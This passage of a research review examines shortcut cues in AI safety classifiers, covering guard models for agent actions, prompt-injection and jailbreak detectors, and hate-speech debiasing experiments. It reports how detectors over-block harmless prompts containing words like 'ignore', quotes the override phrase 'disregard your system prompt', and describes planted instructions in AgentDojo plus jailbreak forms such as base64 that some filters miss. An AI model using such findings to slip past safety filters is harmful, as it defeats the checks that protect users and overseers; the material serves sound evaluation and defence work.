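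Apologies may affect general-purpose models too. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests language models that developers use to judge safety, and concludes that they are not robust to artefacts. One test adds an apology and another adds an offer to help with something else, because models often include these when they refuse an unsafe request.

The shortcut could work through WildGuard's output format, in which the refusal label comes before the label for whether the reply is harmful. In the replies to harmful prompts that Feng and colleagues counted, a "yes" for refusal was always followed by a "no" for harm. Once WildGuard has labelled a reply a refusal, it may therefore output "no" for harm almost automatically.

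The results suggest that some of the flips happen because the classifier mistakes the reply for a refusal, but this can't explain all of them. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label from "compliance" to "refusal" in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the two changes coincided in only 19% of cases.

### Why the training data may not be the cause

The guards with the strongest known imbalance in their training data also had the highest flip rates, except that Llama Guard 3 1B was slightly more vulnerable than GuardReasoner-8B. Feng and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with the imbalance causing the flips. But the guards also differ in other ways. Rao and colleagues built WildGuard on Mistral-7B, while Ghosh and colleagues built their Aegis 2.0 guard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildGuard and GuardReasoner also produce a refusal label,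 which the Nemotron guards don't.

The vulnerable guards' flip rates depend on more than their training data. Both sizes of GuardReasoner were trained on GR-Train, but the smaller model's flip rate averaged 6.3 points higher across two test sets and three positions in the reply. GR-Train also contains the whole WildGuardMix training set, yet GuardReasoner-8B's flip rate is less than half WildGuard's.

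A further difficulty is that refusals could predict "safe" in Aegis 2.0 just as reliably as in WildGuardMix. Ghosh and colleagues also treat a refusal as a safe reply, and Feng and colleagues don't report how the labels combine in Aegis 2.0.

Feng and colleagues point instead to the variety of safe replies in Ghosh and colleagues' dataset. Ghosh and colleagues found that the older model they had used to generate replies complied with many harmful requests, so they had another model write 5,200 safe replies. Some of these refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation towards a safer subject. A guard trained on them can't identify every safe reply by detecting a standard refusal, so it may learn to rely on other features. This explanation is plausible, but the released guards also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't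 isolate the effect of varied replies.

A matched retraining could. Researchers would fine-tune the same base model in the same way on three versions of WildGuardMix:

- the original dataset
- a version with a refusal sentence added to some of the harmful replies, which keep the label "harmful"
- a version with an unrelated sentence added to the same replies

If the flip rate fell close to the control rate only for the model trained on the version with added refusals, the missing combination would probably be the cause. The version with unrelated sentences is needed because training on edited replies might make a guard less sensitive to insertions of any kind.

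Earlier work has done parts of this. Sreedhar and colleagues kept the base model and training data constant to isolate the effect of written reasoning. Rao and colleagues trained six different base models on the WildGuardMix training set, and all six had F1 scores between 75.0 and 78.7 for reply harm on its test set. Those scores can't reveal the shortcut, because the test replies came from the same process as the training replies. Running the insertion test on all six would show how much the flip rate varies between models trained on the same data. Rao and colleagues also trained versions that output only one label, which could show whether the refusal label contributes to the flips.

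Feng and colleagues sharply reduced the flips by switching off some of each guard's internal components. This located the behaviour inside the guard, but they did not identify which training examples produced it.

### Three levels of evidence for agent guards

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending an email or transferring money. A guard can check each action before it happens and block it if it seems unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examine the data that researchers use to evaluate these guards, and separate three questions:

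1. **Does the cue predict the labels?** They write a simple rule that sees only the cue and measure how well it reproduces the labels.
2. **Does the cue go with the guard's decisions?** They compare how often the guard blocks actions in records with and without the cue, ideally among records with the same correct label.
3. **Does changing the cue change the decisions?** They edit the cue, try to keep everything relevant to safety the same, and run the guard on both versions.

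A positive answer to one question is a reason to ask the next, but doesn't answer it. For example, a cue can correlate with the guard's decisions without influencing them, because both depend on something else, such as whether the input is an actual attack.

The records come from *ToolSafe*, for which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected complete runs of agents on existing tests and labelled every step as safe, controversial or unsafe. In AgentDojo, the agent works on an ordinary task while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. Demirkiran and Ernstberger count controversial steps as unsafe, one of the two settings Mou and colleagues use.

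This study's experiments can show that a cue in the test data affects a guard's decisions and score, but they can't trace the cue back to the guard's training data, as Feng and colleagues tried to do. Mou and colleagues trained their guard, TS-Guard, on other datasets. Most of the other guards are general-purpose models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted to judge each action.

### Tool names and a tag in AgentDojo

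The AgentDojo records contain 1,220 steps, of which 352 are unsafe. The attack templates wrap each planted instruction in an INFORMATION tag. All 352 unsafe steps have this tag somewhere in the record, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones, often because the agent read the planted instruction and carried on with its task. A rule that flags every record with the tag has an F1 of 0.687. Also requiring the current tool's name to begin with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", raises F1 to 0.802. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose the verbs after looking at the data, so the second figure may be somewhat too high.

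The tool's name is an even better predictor. Of the 51 tools, 40 have only one label across all their steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that gives each tool the label it most often had in the training portion. Its F1 was 0.901 in five-fold cross-validation that kept all steps from the same interaction together. TS-Guard, the best of the eight guards that Mou and colleagues tested on these records, scored 0.862. The comparison favours the lookup table because it was built from AgentDojo's own labels, but the result shows how high a score is possible without reading the user's request or the planted instruction.

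AgentDojo covers four domains, including banking. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger left each domain out of training in turn, the lookup table's F1 fell to 0.495, mainly because domains rarely share tools.

| Steps in the left-out domains | Number | Unsafe steps caught | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps flagged | Safe steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name seen in training | 211 | 137 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
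| Tool name new | 1,009 | 0 | 209 | 0 | 800 |

For a new tool, the table gives the most common label in its training data, which was always "safe", so it missed all 209 unsafe steps. It did little better on familiar tools, where it flagged 201 of 211 steps. A guard that reads the tool's description might still recognise an unsafe use of a new tool, so this result doesn't directly measure how well guards transfer to new domains.

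### Which guards block records with the tag

Demirkiran and Ernstberger next compared how often seven guards blocked safe steps with and without the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239 of the 321 safe steps with the tag (74.5%) and 2 of the 547 without it (0.4%). The gap was 10.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the other five guards, including TS-Guard.

Haiku's gap of 74 points suggests a shortcut, but the tag may not be the cause, because records with the tag also contain a real planted instruction. Haiku may be blocking the action because it detects the attack but not that the agent ignored it. That would still be a mistake, but removing or rewording the tag might not correct it. The records also differ in their requests, tools and arguments.

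### Changing the tag and the tool names

To separate the tag from its surroundings, the team selected 64 steps with the tag: eight safe and eight unsafe ones from each of the four domains. They fixed this selection before running any guard on the edited versions, so they couldn't pick examples that happened to produce an effect. They made four edits to each step:

- They replaced the tag with one that describes its contents as untrusted external content, and left the contents unchanged.
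- They replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code throughout the record, and kept its description and arguments.
- They made both changes together.
- They changed only the spacing of the data format that holds the record.

The last edit, to the spacing, is a control. It carries no information about safety, but almost any change to a language model's input can change its output. If new spacing changed as many decisions as a new tag, this general sensitivity could explain the tag's effect.

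The same model can also give different answers to identical inputs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran each version three times, or 960 calls per model, and calculated how much each edit changed the average share of calls that blocked the action. They mixed the original and edited versions in the running order so that a gradual change in the company's service would not be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

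Luna's results show why repeating the calls matters. In single pairs of calls, its decisions differed 6% to 7% of the time after an edit, about as often as they differed between two calls with identical inputs, and the changes went in both directions equally. A researcher who made only one call per version could easily have mistaken this variation for sensitivity to the tag.

For Haiku, the edits did change the decisions:

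| Edit | Change in blocking, all 64 steps | Change in blocking, 32 safe steps | Steps blocked less often | Steps blocked more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag rewritten | −8.33 points | −16.67 points | 6 | 0 |
| Tools renamed | +11.46 points | +22.92 points | 2 | 9 |
| Both | −2.60 points | −5.21 points | 5 | 2 |
| Spacing only | −1.56 points | −3.13 points | 2 | 2 |

With the placebo's effect subtracted, rewriting the tag lowered blocking by 6.77 points (95% range 1.61 to 12.82), and renaming the tools raised it by 13.02 points (95% range 4.92 to 21.72). The ranges are wide because few steps changed. The 64 steps are also not a random sample of the benchmark.

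Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits affected only false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that it blocked about 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% after the tag changed and 76% after the tools were renamed. Someone comparing guards on this benchmark could therefore judge Haiku differently depending on how the records present the same actions.

Luna had blocked safe steps with the tag more often in the earlier comparison, but rewriting the tag changed its blocking by 0.00 points and renaming the tools changed it by 1.04. The ranges still include effects of three or four points. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tag changed. The rule based on the tag and the 11 verbs would have changed its decision on 42, so TS-Guard doesn't follow that rule.

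AgentHarm provides further evidence that TS-Guard uses more than the tool's name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, was labelled safe in one context and unsafe in another. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones. Within groups, the score was higher for the unsafe context in 11 and equal in the other five.

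### Why the tag may be legitimate evidence

Haiku's response to the tag isn't necessarily a shortcut. The tag shows that text came from outside, and a guard needs this information to tell a planted instruction from a user's request. In a paired edit, the response would indicate a shortcut only if the new tag preserved everything that matters to the correct decision.

The replacement tag probably doesn't preserve the original's full meaning, because it explicitly labels the text as untrusted, while the original labels it only as information. Haiku may have blocked fewer safe actions because the new tag made it clearer that the planted text was data and that the agent had not acted on it. Or it may have blocked more of them with the original tag because that tag resembles published examples of attacks in its training data. The first explanation would be a reasonable use of better information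 and the second a shortcut, and this experiment can't distinguish them.

Renaming the tools has a similar problem. A name such as "send_money" helps a guard understand an action, even when a description is available. A guard might reasonably be more cautious about a tool whose name is a random code, and developers rarely use such names. The results show that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have blinded human reviewers check that the correct decision stayed the same.

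A better test of the tag might use several neutral labels that all identify the text as external equally clearly. If Haiku's decisions still varied with the label, that would be stronger evidence that the wording is a spurious cue. For the tools, researchers could swap one natural name for another, such as "send_money" for "transfer_funds".

### Counting steps or interactions in AgentHarm

A benchmark's construction can also distort a guard's score without changing its decisions. The AgentHarm records contain 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each, and the 125 harmless ones average only 1.6 or 1.7. Every step in a harmful interaction counts as unsafe, including the 315 that Mou and colleagues labelled controversial. Some of these may be harmless actions taken during a harmful task.

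As a result, 72% of the steps are unsafe, and a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.836. Four of the eight guards that Mou and colleagues tested scored lower, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 0.848.

TS-Guard's F1 is 0.902 when every step counts equally. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated it with every interaction counting equally, so each step in a seven-step interaction has one-seventh the weight of a single-step interaction. F1 fell to 0.719, although the guard's decisions were the same. The published figures are enough to work out why the score changed.

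| Measure | Steps count equally | Interactions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight that is unsafe | 72% | 37% |
| Recall | 97% | About 97% |
| False positive rate | 46% | About 42% |
| Precision | 84% | About 57% |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| F1 of a guard that blocks everything | 0.836 | 0.535 |

Recall barely changes and the false positive rate falls slightly. F1 drops because harmless interactions now have more weight, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the guard blocks. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe steps the guard passes, rises from 0.754 to 0.776. TS-Guard's lead over a guard that blocks everything also grows, from about 0.07 to 0.18. The lower F1 therefore doesn't indicate that TS-Guard relies on a shortcut.

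Counting steps is better for estimating how many individual actions a guard will judge correctly, and counting interactions for estimating how many it will judge correctly across users' tasks. Counting steps may give some material too much weight, because 57 of the 72 harmful interactions contain repeated segment identifiers and none of the harmless ones do.

Neither count reflects ordinary use, where harmful requests are probably much rarer. If 1% of interactions were harmful and TS-Guard kept its recall and false positive rate from the interaction-weighted results, only about 2% of what it blocked would be harmful.

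## Tests of released detectors

Companies often keep their detectors' training data private, so outsiders can't search it for cues that a detector might use as shortcuts. Outsiders can still run the detector on texts that a shortcut would misclassify and study its errors. These tests measure how the detector behaves but reveal much less about why, because several causes can produce the same errors.

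### Functional tests for hate speech

Röttger and colleagues built an early collection of such tests, *HateCheck*, because ordinary test sets can share the gaps and biases of the datasets they come from. They defined 29 functional tests using earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Each test is a set of short texts that use language in a similar way and have the same correct label, so a low score on one suggests a particular weakness.

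Many of the harmless tests are counterparts of hateful ones. A detector that flags every slur will do well on slurs used as abuse but fail on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. A detector that reacts to hateful phrases may also flag a sentence that negates one, or a post that quotes hate speech to object to it.

HateCheck tested near-state-of-the-art transformer models and two popular commercial products, and reported critical weaknesses. A product that fails on reclaimed slurs may rely on keywords, but it may also follow a stricter label convention or have been trained on too few examples of them.

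*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It includes tests for quoted hate but not for reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so a detector could pass every test and still flag every reclaimed slur. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used the multilingual tests, which contain 36,582 examples, on a general-purpose chatbot. Röttger and colleagues also used contrasts of this kind for harmful requests in XSTest.

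### NotInject and over-defence

Prompt-attack detectors can have a similar problem with words like "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) describe a detector from ProtectAI that flags a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack. They built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences, to measure this over-defence. The paper appeared in 2025 as *PIGuard*, with a detector that Li and Liu trained to avoid the problem.

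They made the sentences in four steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then subtracted one rank from the other. A word that ranks 40th in the attacks and 2,040th in the harmless prompts has a difference of 2,000, which makes it a candidate.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed words that didn't seem typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the rest, and Li and Liu kept 113 trigger words.
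3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. The model checked the sentences for hidden attacks, and people reviewed them.

The trigger words come from public datasets, not from the undisclosed data used to train each detector. NotInject therefore tests whether a detector reacts to words that are common in known attacks, regardless of where it learned to do so.

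Li and Liu also tested the detectors on other harmless prompts and on attacks. The table shows the share of harmless texts flagged, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
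| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the 339 sentences. But it also flagged almost three-quarters of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words can't be the main reason for its false alarms. Some of those prompts come from the WildGuard benchmark, which contains harmless requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and Prompt Guard may have flagged them because of those tactics.

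The evidence for a trigger-word effect is stronger for ProtectAI's detector, which flagged three times as many NotInject sentences as other harmless prompts. Li and Liu also show that it gives "ignore" a very high attention weight in the question about the warning. Attention weights indicate how a network combines information from different words, but a high weight doesn't prove that the word determined the decision. Li, Yu and colleagues provide better evidence with their word-removal test, which cut this detector's false alarms by more than half.

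Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a program that never flags anything would score 100%. Li and Liu's description of ProtectAI's 57% accuracy as close to random guessing is therefore misleading. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100% on NotInject, but it also missed 72% of the attacks it was tested on.

Scores for commercial services may also go out of date. Lakera Guard flagged 42 of the 339 sentences in Li and Liu's test, so it flagged at most 37% of the 113 sentences with three trigger words. Li, Yu and colleagues later reported 58.5% for the same group. The company may have changed its service, or the two teams may have used different settings.

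Biswas also used NotInject as one of five conditions for testing detectors, and fixed each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset from deepset. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject sentences. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer model, flagged 19% and 13%, far fewer than the original Prompt Guard had in Li and Liu's test. A generally low threshold can't easily explain ProtectAI's result, since the detector flagged only 1% of the harmless deepset prompts at the same threshold. However, those prompts differ from NotInject in more than their trigger words.

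### Jailbreak form and harmful content

A detector that reacts to signs of an attack may miss a harmful request that has none. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post by researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes BELLS, a benchmark that independently varies how harmful a request is and whether it is written as a jailbreak. The researchers used 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten with jailbreak techniques.

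Leaving out borderline requests, a filter for harmful content and a filter for jailbreaks should give different answers on two of the four combinations:

| Prompt | Filter for harmful content | Filter for jailbreak form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, asked plainly | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful, asked plainly | Flag | Pass |
| Harmless, in a jailbreak | Pass | Flag |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak | Flag | Flag |

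In tests from early 2025, many specialised products behaved more like detectors of jailbreak formatting than of harmful content. Products flagged questions in jailbreak templates even when the question was how to make hot chocolate. Yet ProtectAI's LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction.

The products also missed some kinds of jailbreak. LLM Guard did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests written in base64, a simple encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The researchers conclude that such products detect superficial patterns rather than what the text means.

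A detection rate of 0% in a single category is a rough estimate. The benchmark has 330 plainly worded harmful prompts in 11 categories, or about 30 per category if they are evenly divided. A detector that catches 10% of such requests on average would miss all 30 about 4% of the time. The results still rule out reliable detection in those categories.

The benchmark's overall score can hide the pattern visible on the two axes. It weights catching harmful jailbreaks at 25%, catching plain harmful requests at 25% and avoiding false alarms on plain harmless requests at 50%. A product that flagged every jailbreak and nothing else would score 25 + 0 + 50 = 75 out of 100, while one that flagged nothing would score 50. The researchers left harmless jailbreaks out of the score because they consider the correct label ambiguous, so flagging the hot chocolate question does not lower a product's score.

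If a developer built a product to detect jailbreaks, it may be correct for the product to flag a harmless question in a jailbreak template and to pass a plain question about bombs. The researchers reply that a filter in real use has to handle many kinds of misuse. This is a good reason not to rely on a jailbreak detector alone, but it doesn't show that the detector learned the wrong rule for its own task.

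The same issue affects the BELLS comparison of specialised products with general-purpose language models. The general models did better when the researchers asked them to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, which is the exact task that BELLS measures. Developers may also have set the specialised products to flag sparingly, because false alarms annoy customers. The researchers accept this possibility but object to the choice because it lets more harmful requests through.

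### Hard harmless prompts and unusual formats

A language model wrote NotInject's sentences and had to include particular words, so they may not resemble what people type. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) used 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts. They selected 872 by topic from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. The other 600 were written for the benchmark to look like attacks without containing one. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 sampled prompts was harmless and agreed on 199.

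Shire and Kim also put 333 of the harmless prompts into three unusual formats: inside JSON (a data-exchange format), surrounded by other text, and after a prefix that resembles a system prompt. The table shows how four released detectors performed at their default settings. The "attacks caught" column comes from a separate, ordinary test set.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Public prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged | Reformatted prompts flagged |
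|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

ProtectAI's detector had a false positive rate five times as high on the specially written prompts as on the public ones. A benchmark made only of specially written prompts could therefore greatly overstate how often this detector blocks real questions about security. Even the public prompts are not a random sample, because Shire and Kim chose them for their subject.

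A prompt's format also seems to affect whether it is flagged. ProtectAI's detector flagged 21.6% of all the hard harmless prompts and 45.3% of the reformatted ones. The reformatted texts come from a subset of the same prompts, so the format is probably responsible for much of the increase. The comparison is close to a paired edit, but annotators didn't check that the reformatted prompts were still harmless. That is most doubtful for prompts given a prefix that imitates a system prompt, since attackers use such prefixes too.

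Llama Guard's false alarms may instead come from a mismatch between the labels and its task. The annotators judged whether a prompt was an injection, while Llama Guard is designed to flag harmful content more broadly. Many of the public prompts come from real chatbot conversations, which can include harmful requests that aren't injections. Flagging such a request is correct for Llama Guard's task, but this test counts it as a false alarm.

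Shire and Kim argue that training specifically on injections causes over-defence. They base this partly on DeBERTa-PI, which, like some of their own detectors, flagged more of the public prompts than of the written ones. The other results don't fit this explanation well. ProtectAI's injection detector flagged more of the written prompts, while Llama Guard, a general safety model, flagged more of the public ones. ProtectAI's detector also flagged fewer public prompts than either general safety model.

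### A comparison with known training data

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own, so we know the training data for these. The best was based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that data, but 31.4% of the public hard prompts and 81.1% of the reformatted ones.

In a test of thresholds in small steps across five training runs, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public hard prompts. For the DeBERTa detector, the lowest flagging rate that met the F1 requirement averaged 22.6%. In one run, the detector gave about a third of all the hard harmless prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would have changed few decisions.

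The simplest of the three detectors adds up weights for words and word pairs, so Shire and Kim could inspect them. "Disregard", "directives" and "system" had large weights towards "attack". The detector assigned a 0.717 probability of attack to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. The weights directly support the shortcut explanation for this detector. Shire and Kim don't have comparable evidence for the DeBERTa detector and call the same explanation a hypothesis.

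The detectors may also have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of safety. In their training data, GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless prompt, while about half of the attacks came from public datasets. A detector that learned this cue could have flagged public prompts because people had written them.

Style alone can't explain the errors, though. Another of their detectors flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts and 1% of harmless financial texts from outside sources, but about 25% of legal texts. Instructions such as "act as a..." also mattered. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of the public hard prompts with such instructions and 24.7% of the others. Among prompts in the largest collection that matched the topic filter but didn't discuss AI, the rates were 62.7% and 38.3%, so differences between collections don't explain the whole gap.

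### Detectors with opposite errors

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin compared released detectors with his activation probe. His datasets cover several kinds of attack, which makes it easier to see what each detector responds to.

| Prompts | ProtectAI v2 | deepset v2 | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0.0% | 99.8% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% | 48.5% | 28.9% |
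| Injections in outside material caught | 8.0% | Over 99.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Password-extraction attempts caught | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.2% | 82.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The first two columns and the last two come from separate comparisons. The probe's results differ by up to about three points between the two comparisons, so small differences across the table mean little.

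ProtectAI's detector caught none of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. But its two labels are "safe" and "injection", as Biswas notes, and a plain request for bomb-making instructions isn't an injection. Even a perfect injection detector could catch none of these requests. The ProtectAI detector's 8% detection rate on injections hidden in emails and other outside material is much more serious, because it is meant to detect these.

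Llama Guard's results are almost the reverse, and a narrow task could also explain them. It is designed to detect harmful content, and it caught nearly all the harmful requests but few of the attempts to extract a password. Its low score on jailbreaks is harder to explain this way, since many jailbreaks contain a harmful request.

The deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks overall, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so its high catch rate is weak evidence that it can recognise attacks. If deepset built the detector only for injections, the 99.8% of plain harmful requests it flagged would also be false alarms.

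A poorly placed threshold could have caused some of these errors, as well as some of the probe's errors on left-out datasets. Fomin's figures for deepset are for a single threshold setting, so they can't show how much a higher threshold would help.

Raising the threshold doesn't always solve the problem. Shire and Kim raised DeBERTa-PI's from 0.5 to 0.986, the value that gave the best F1 on their validation data. The detector still flagged 69.4% of the hard harmless prompts, down from 80.4%, and every reformatted one. The share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 94.4% to 88.7%.

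The perfect scores on password extraction need a control as well. All the prompts in this category share the system message containing the secret password. Fomin also converted conversations into plain text with speaker labels before passing them to the ProtectAI and deepset detectors. These detectors may have recognised the extraction attempts, or they may have reacted to the system message or the labels. Testing harmless questions with the same system message and format would help distinguish these explanations.

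Private training data makes the comparison with Fomin's probe uncertain too. In his test, the probe never trained on the dataset it was tested on, and it caught between 67% and 79% of each kind of attack while flagging 6.5% of harmless prompts. A released detector may have trained on some of the same public datasets, which would inflate its score on them. Without a list of its training sources, outsiders can't tell which of its results measure performance on unfamiliar data.

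## Experiments that try to remove a shortcut

If a classifier relies on a cue, weakening the cue's influence should reduce the errors it causes and leave most other decisions unchanged. Trying to fix the classifier therefore also tests whether the cue mattered. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 40% of harmless prompts that contain "ignore". Its developer adds 1,000 harmless prompts containing the word to the training data and retrains the detector, and that rate falls to 10%.

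This result alone doesn't show that the word "ignore" was responsible, because adding harmless examples of any kind tends to make a classifier flag less. The developer should also train a control version with 1,000 ordinary harmless prompts. If that version flags 35%, the added uses of "ignore" account for 25 points of the 30-point drop. Both versions should also be tested on attacks, because a classifier can reduce false alarms simply by flagging less of everything.

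### Filtering out easy examples

One way to try to remove a shortcut is to discard the training examples that a model could classify using simple cues. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of this method in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using about 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. They counted "abusive" and "hateful" tweets as toxic and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to detect them.

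The first method, AFLite, trains several linear classifiers on different parts of the data and tests them on tweets left out of their training. It discards the tweets that most of these classifiers label correctly, then repeats until the dataset shrinks to a chosen size.

The other method, data maps, follows one model through training. After each pass through the data, it records the probability the model gives to each tweet's correct label. A tweet with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 is easy, one with 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10 is hard, and one with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 is ambiguous.

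Zhou and colleagues used each method to select a third of the training tweets, keeping the share of toxic tweets the same. A random third served as the control.

| Training tweets | Correlation between swear words and toxic label | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 64.7% | 10.2% | 94.2% |
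| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2% | 9.3% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 0.60 | 68.0% | 11.3% | 93.9% |
| Ambiguous | 0.58 | 64.4% | 7.4% | 94.3% |
| Hard | 0.58 | 62.0% | 6.3% | 94.5% |
| Easy | 0.77 | 60.3% | 5.9% | 94.0% |

Training on the hard tweets reduced false alarms on identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" by about a third compared with the random control, and overall accuracy rose slightly. It had much less effect on swear words. Even among the hard tweets, swear words had a correlation of 0.58 with the toxic label, so using them still helped the classifier predict toxicity.

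Swear words and identity terms were more strongly associated with toxicity in the easy tweets than in the full data, but the classifier trained on the easy tweets had the fewest false alarms in both categories. It was also worse overall at classifying tweets with identity terms, with an F1 of 86.8 compared with 89.8 for the original, so it must have missed more of the toxic ones. A weaker correlation in the data is therefore not a reliable sign that a classifier will make fewer false alarms.

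False alarms on harmless tweets containing slurs hardly changed under any filter. But the published scores imply that the test set had only 14 such tweets, too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Training against a list of words

Another approach keeps all the data but discourages the classifier from using particular words. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier to make joint predictions with a simple model whose only input was the number of listed words in each tweet. When the word counts already gave the right answer, learning the same cue in the main classifier did little to improve the joint prediction. The team then discarded the simple model and tested the main classifier alone.

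Using a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms, the method cut false alarms on harmless tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 44.6%, far more than any filter did. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%, and F1 on tweets with swear words fell from 97.3 to 90.4. The drop in false alarms is good evidence that the original classifier relied on these words. The loss of accuracy suggests that the words were also useful, at least for predicting this dataset's labels.

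The method also helped on a set of 3,000 specially written sentences, where the toxic ones contained almost no swear words. Filtering the data did not help on this set, and every classifier still did badly on it.

An earlier experiment penalised a classifier for relying on identity terms. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They collected 25 identity terms that a simple word-based classifier had weighted heavily, such as "muslim" and "black", and trained a stronger classifier to minimise

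loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the identity terms in a post. The importance φ(w) is the average change in the "hate" score when the word is hidden, with the nearby words replaced by alternatives from a language model. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If hiding "muslim" lowers the score by 2 on average, a penalty with α = 0.1 adds 0.4 to the loss.

Because the nearby words are replaced, φ(w) measures what the word contributes regardless of its immediate context. The classifier can still use the word in combination with its neighbours. Deleting the word from every post would prevent this, so Kennedy and colleagues tested deletion for comparison. They counted false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms, and they assumed the articles were not hate speech.

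| Method | F1 on Gab posts | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

These are averages over ten training runs. The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deletion did and lost less recall. Its recall on Gab posts was 69.4%, compared with 60.1% for deletion. The weak penalty's higher F1 is within the variation between runs, so it may not be a real improvement.

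Deletion and the penalty each more than halved the false alarms, so the identity terms probably caused many of them. But the classifier still flagged about 10% of the articles with the terms removed, so it must also have responded to something else, perhaps the subjects of the articles.

### Why dialect bias was harder to remove

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the association between African American English and toxicity. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model and measured false alarms on harmless tweets in African American English. They then ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so comparing the results for Black and white authors assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

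| Training data or method | Harmless dialect tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Hard tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Some dialect tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

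Training on the hard tweets reduced false alarms on the dialect by about three points, but it didn't reduce the relative difference between the two groups of authors, because the classifier flagged fewer tweets from both. African American authors' tweets were 1.74 times as likely to be flagged with the original data and 1.84 times as likely with the hard tweets.

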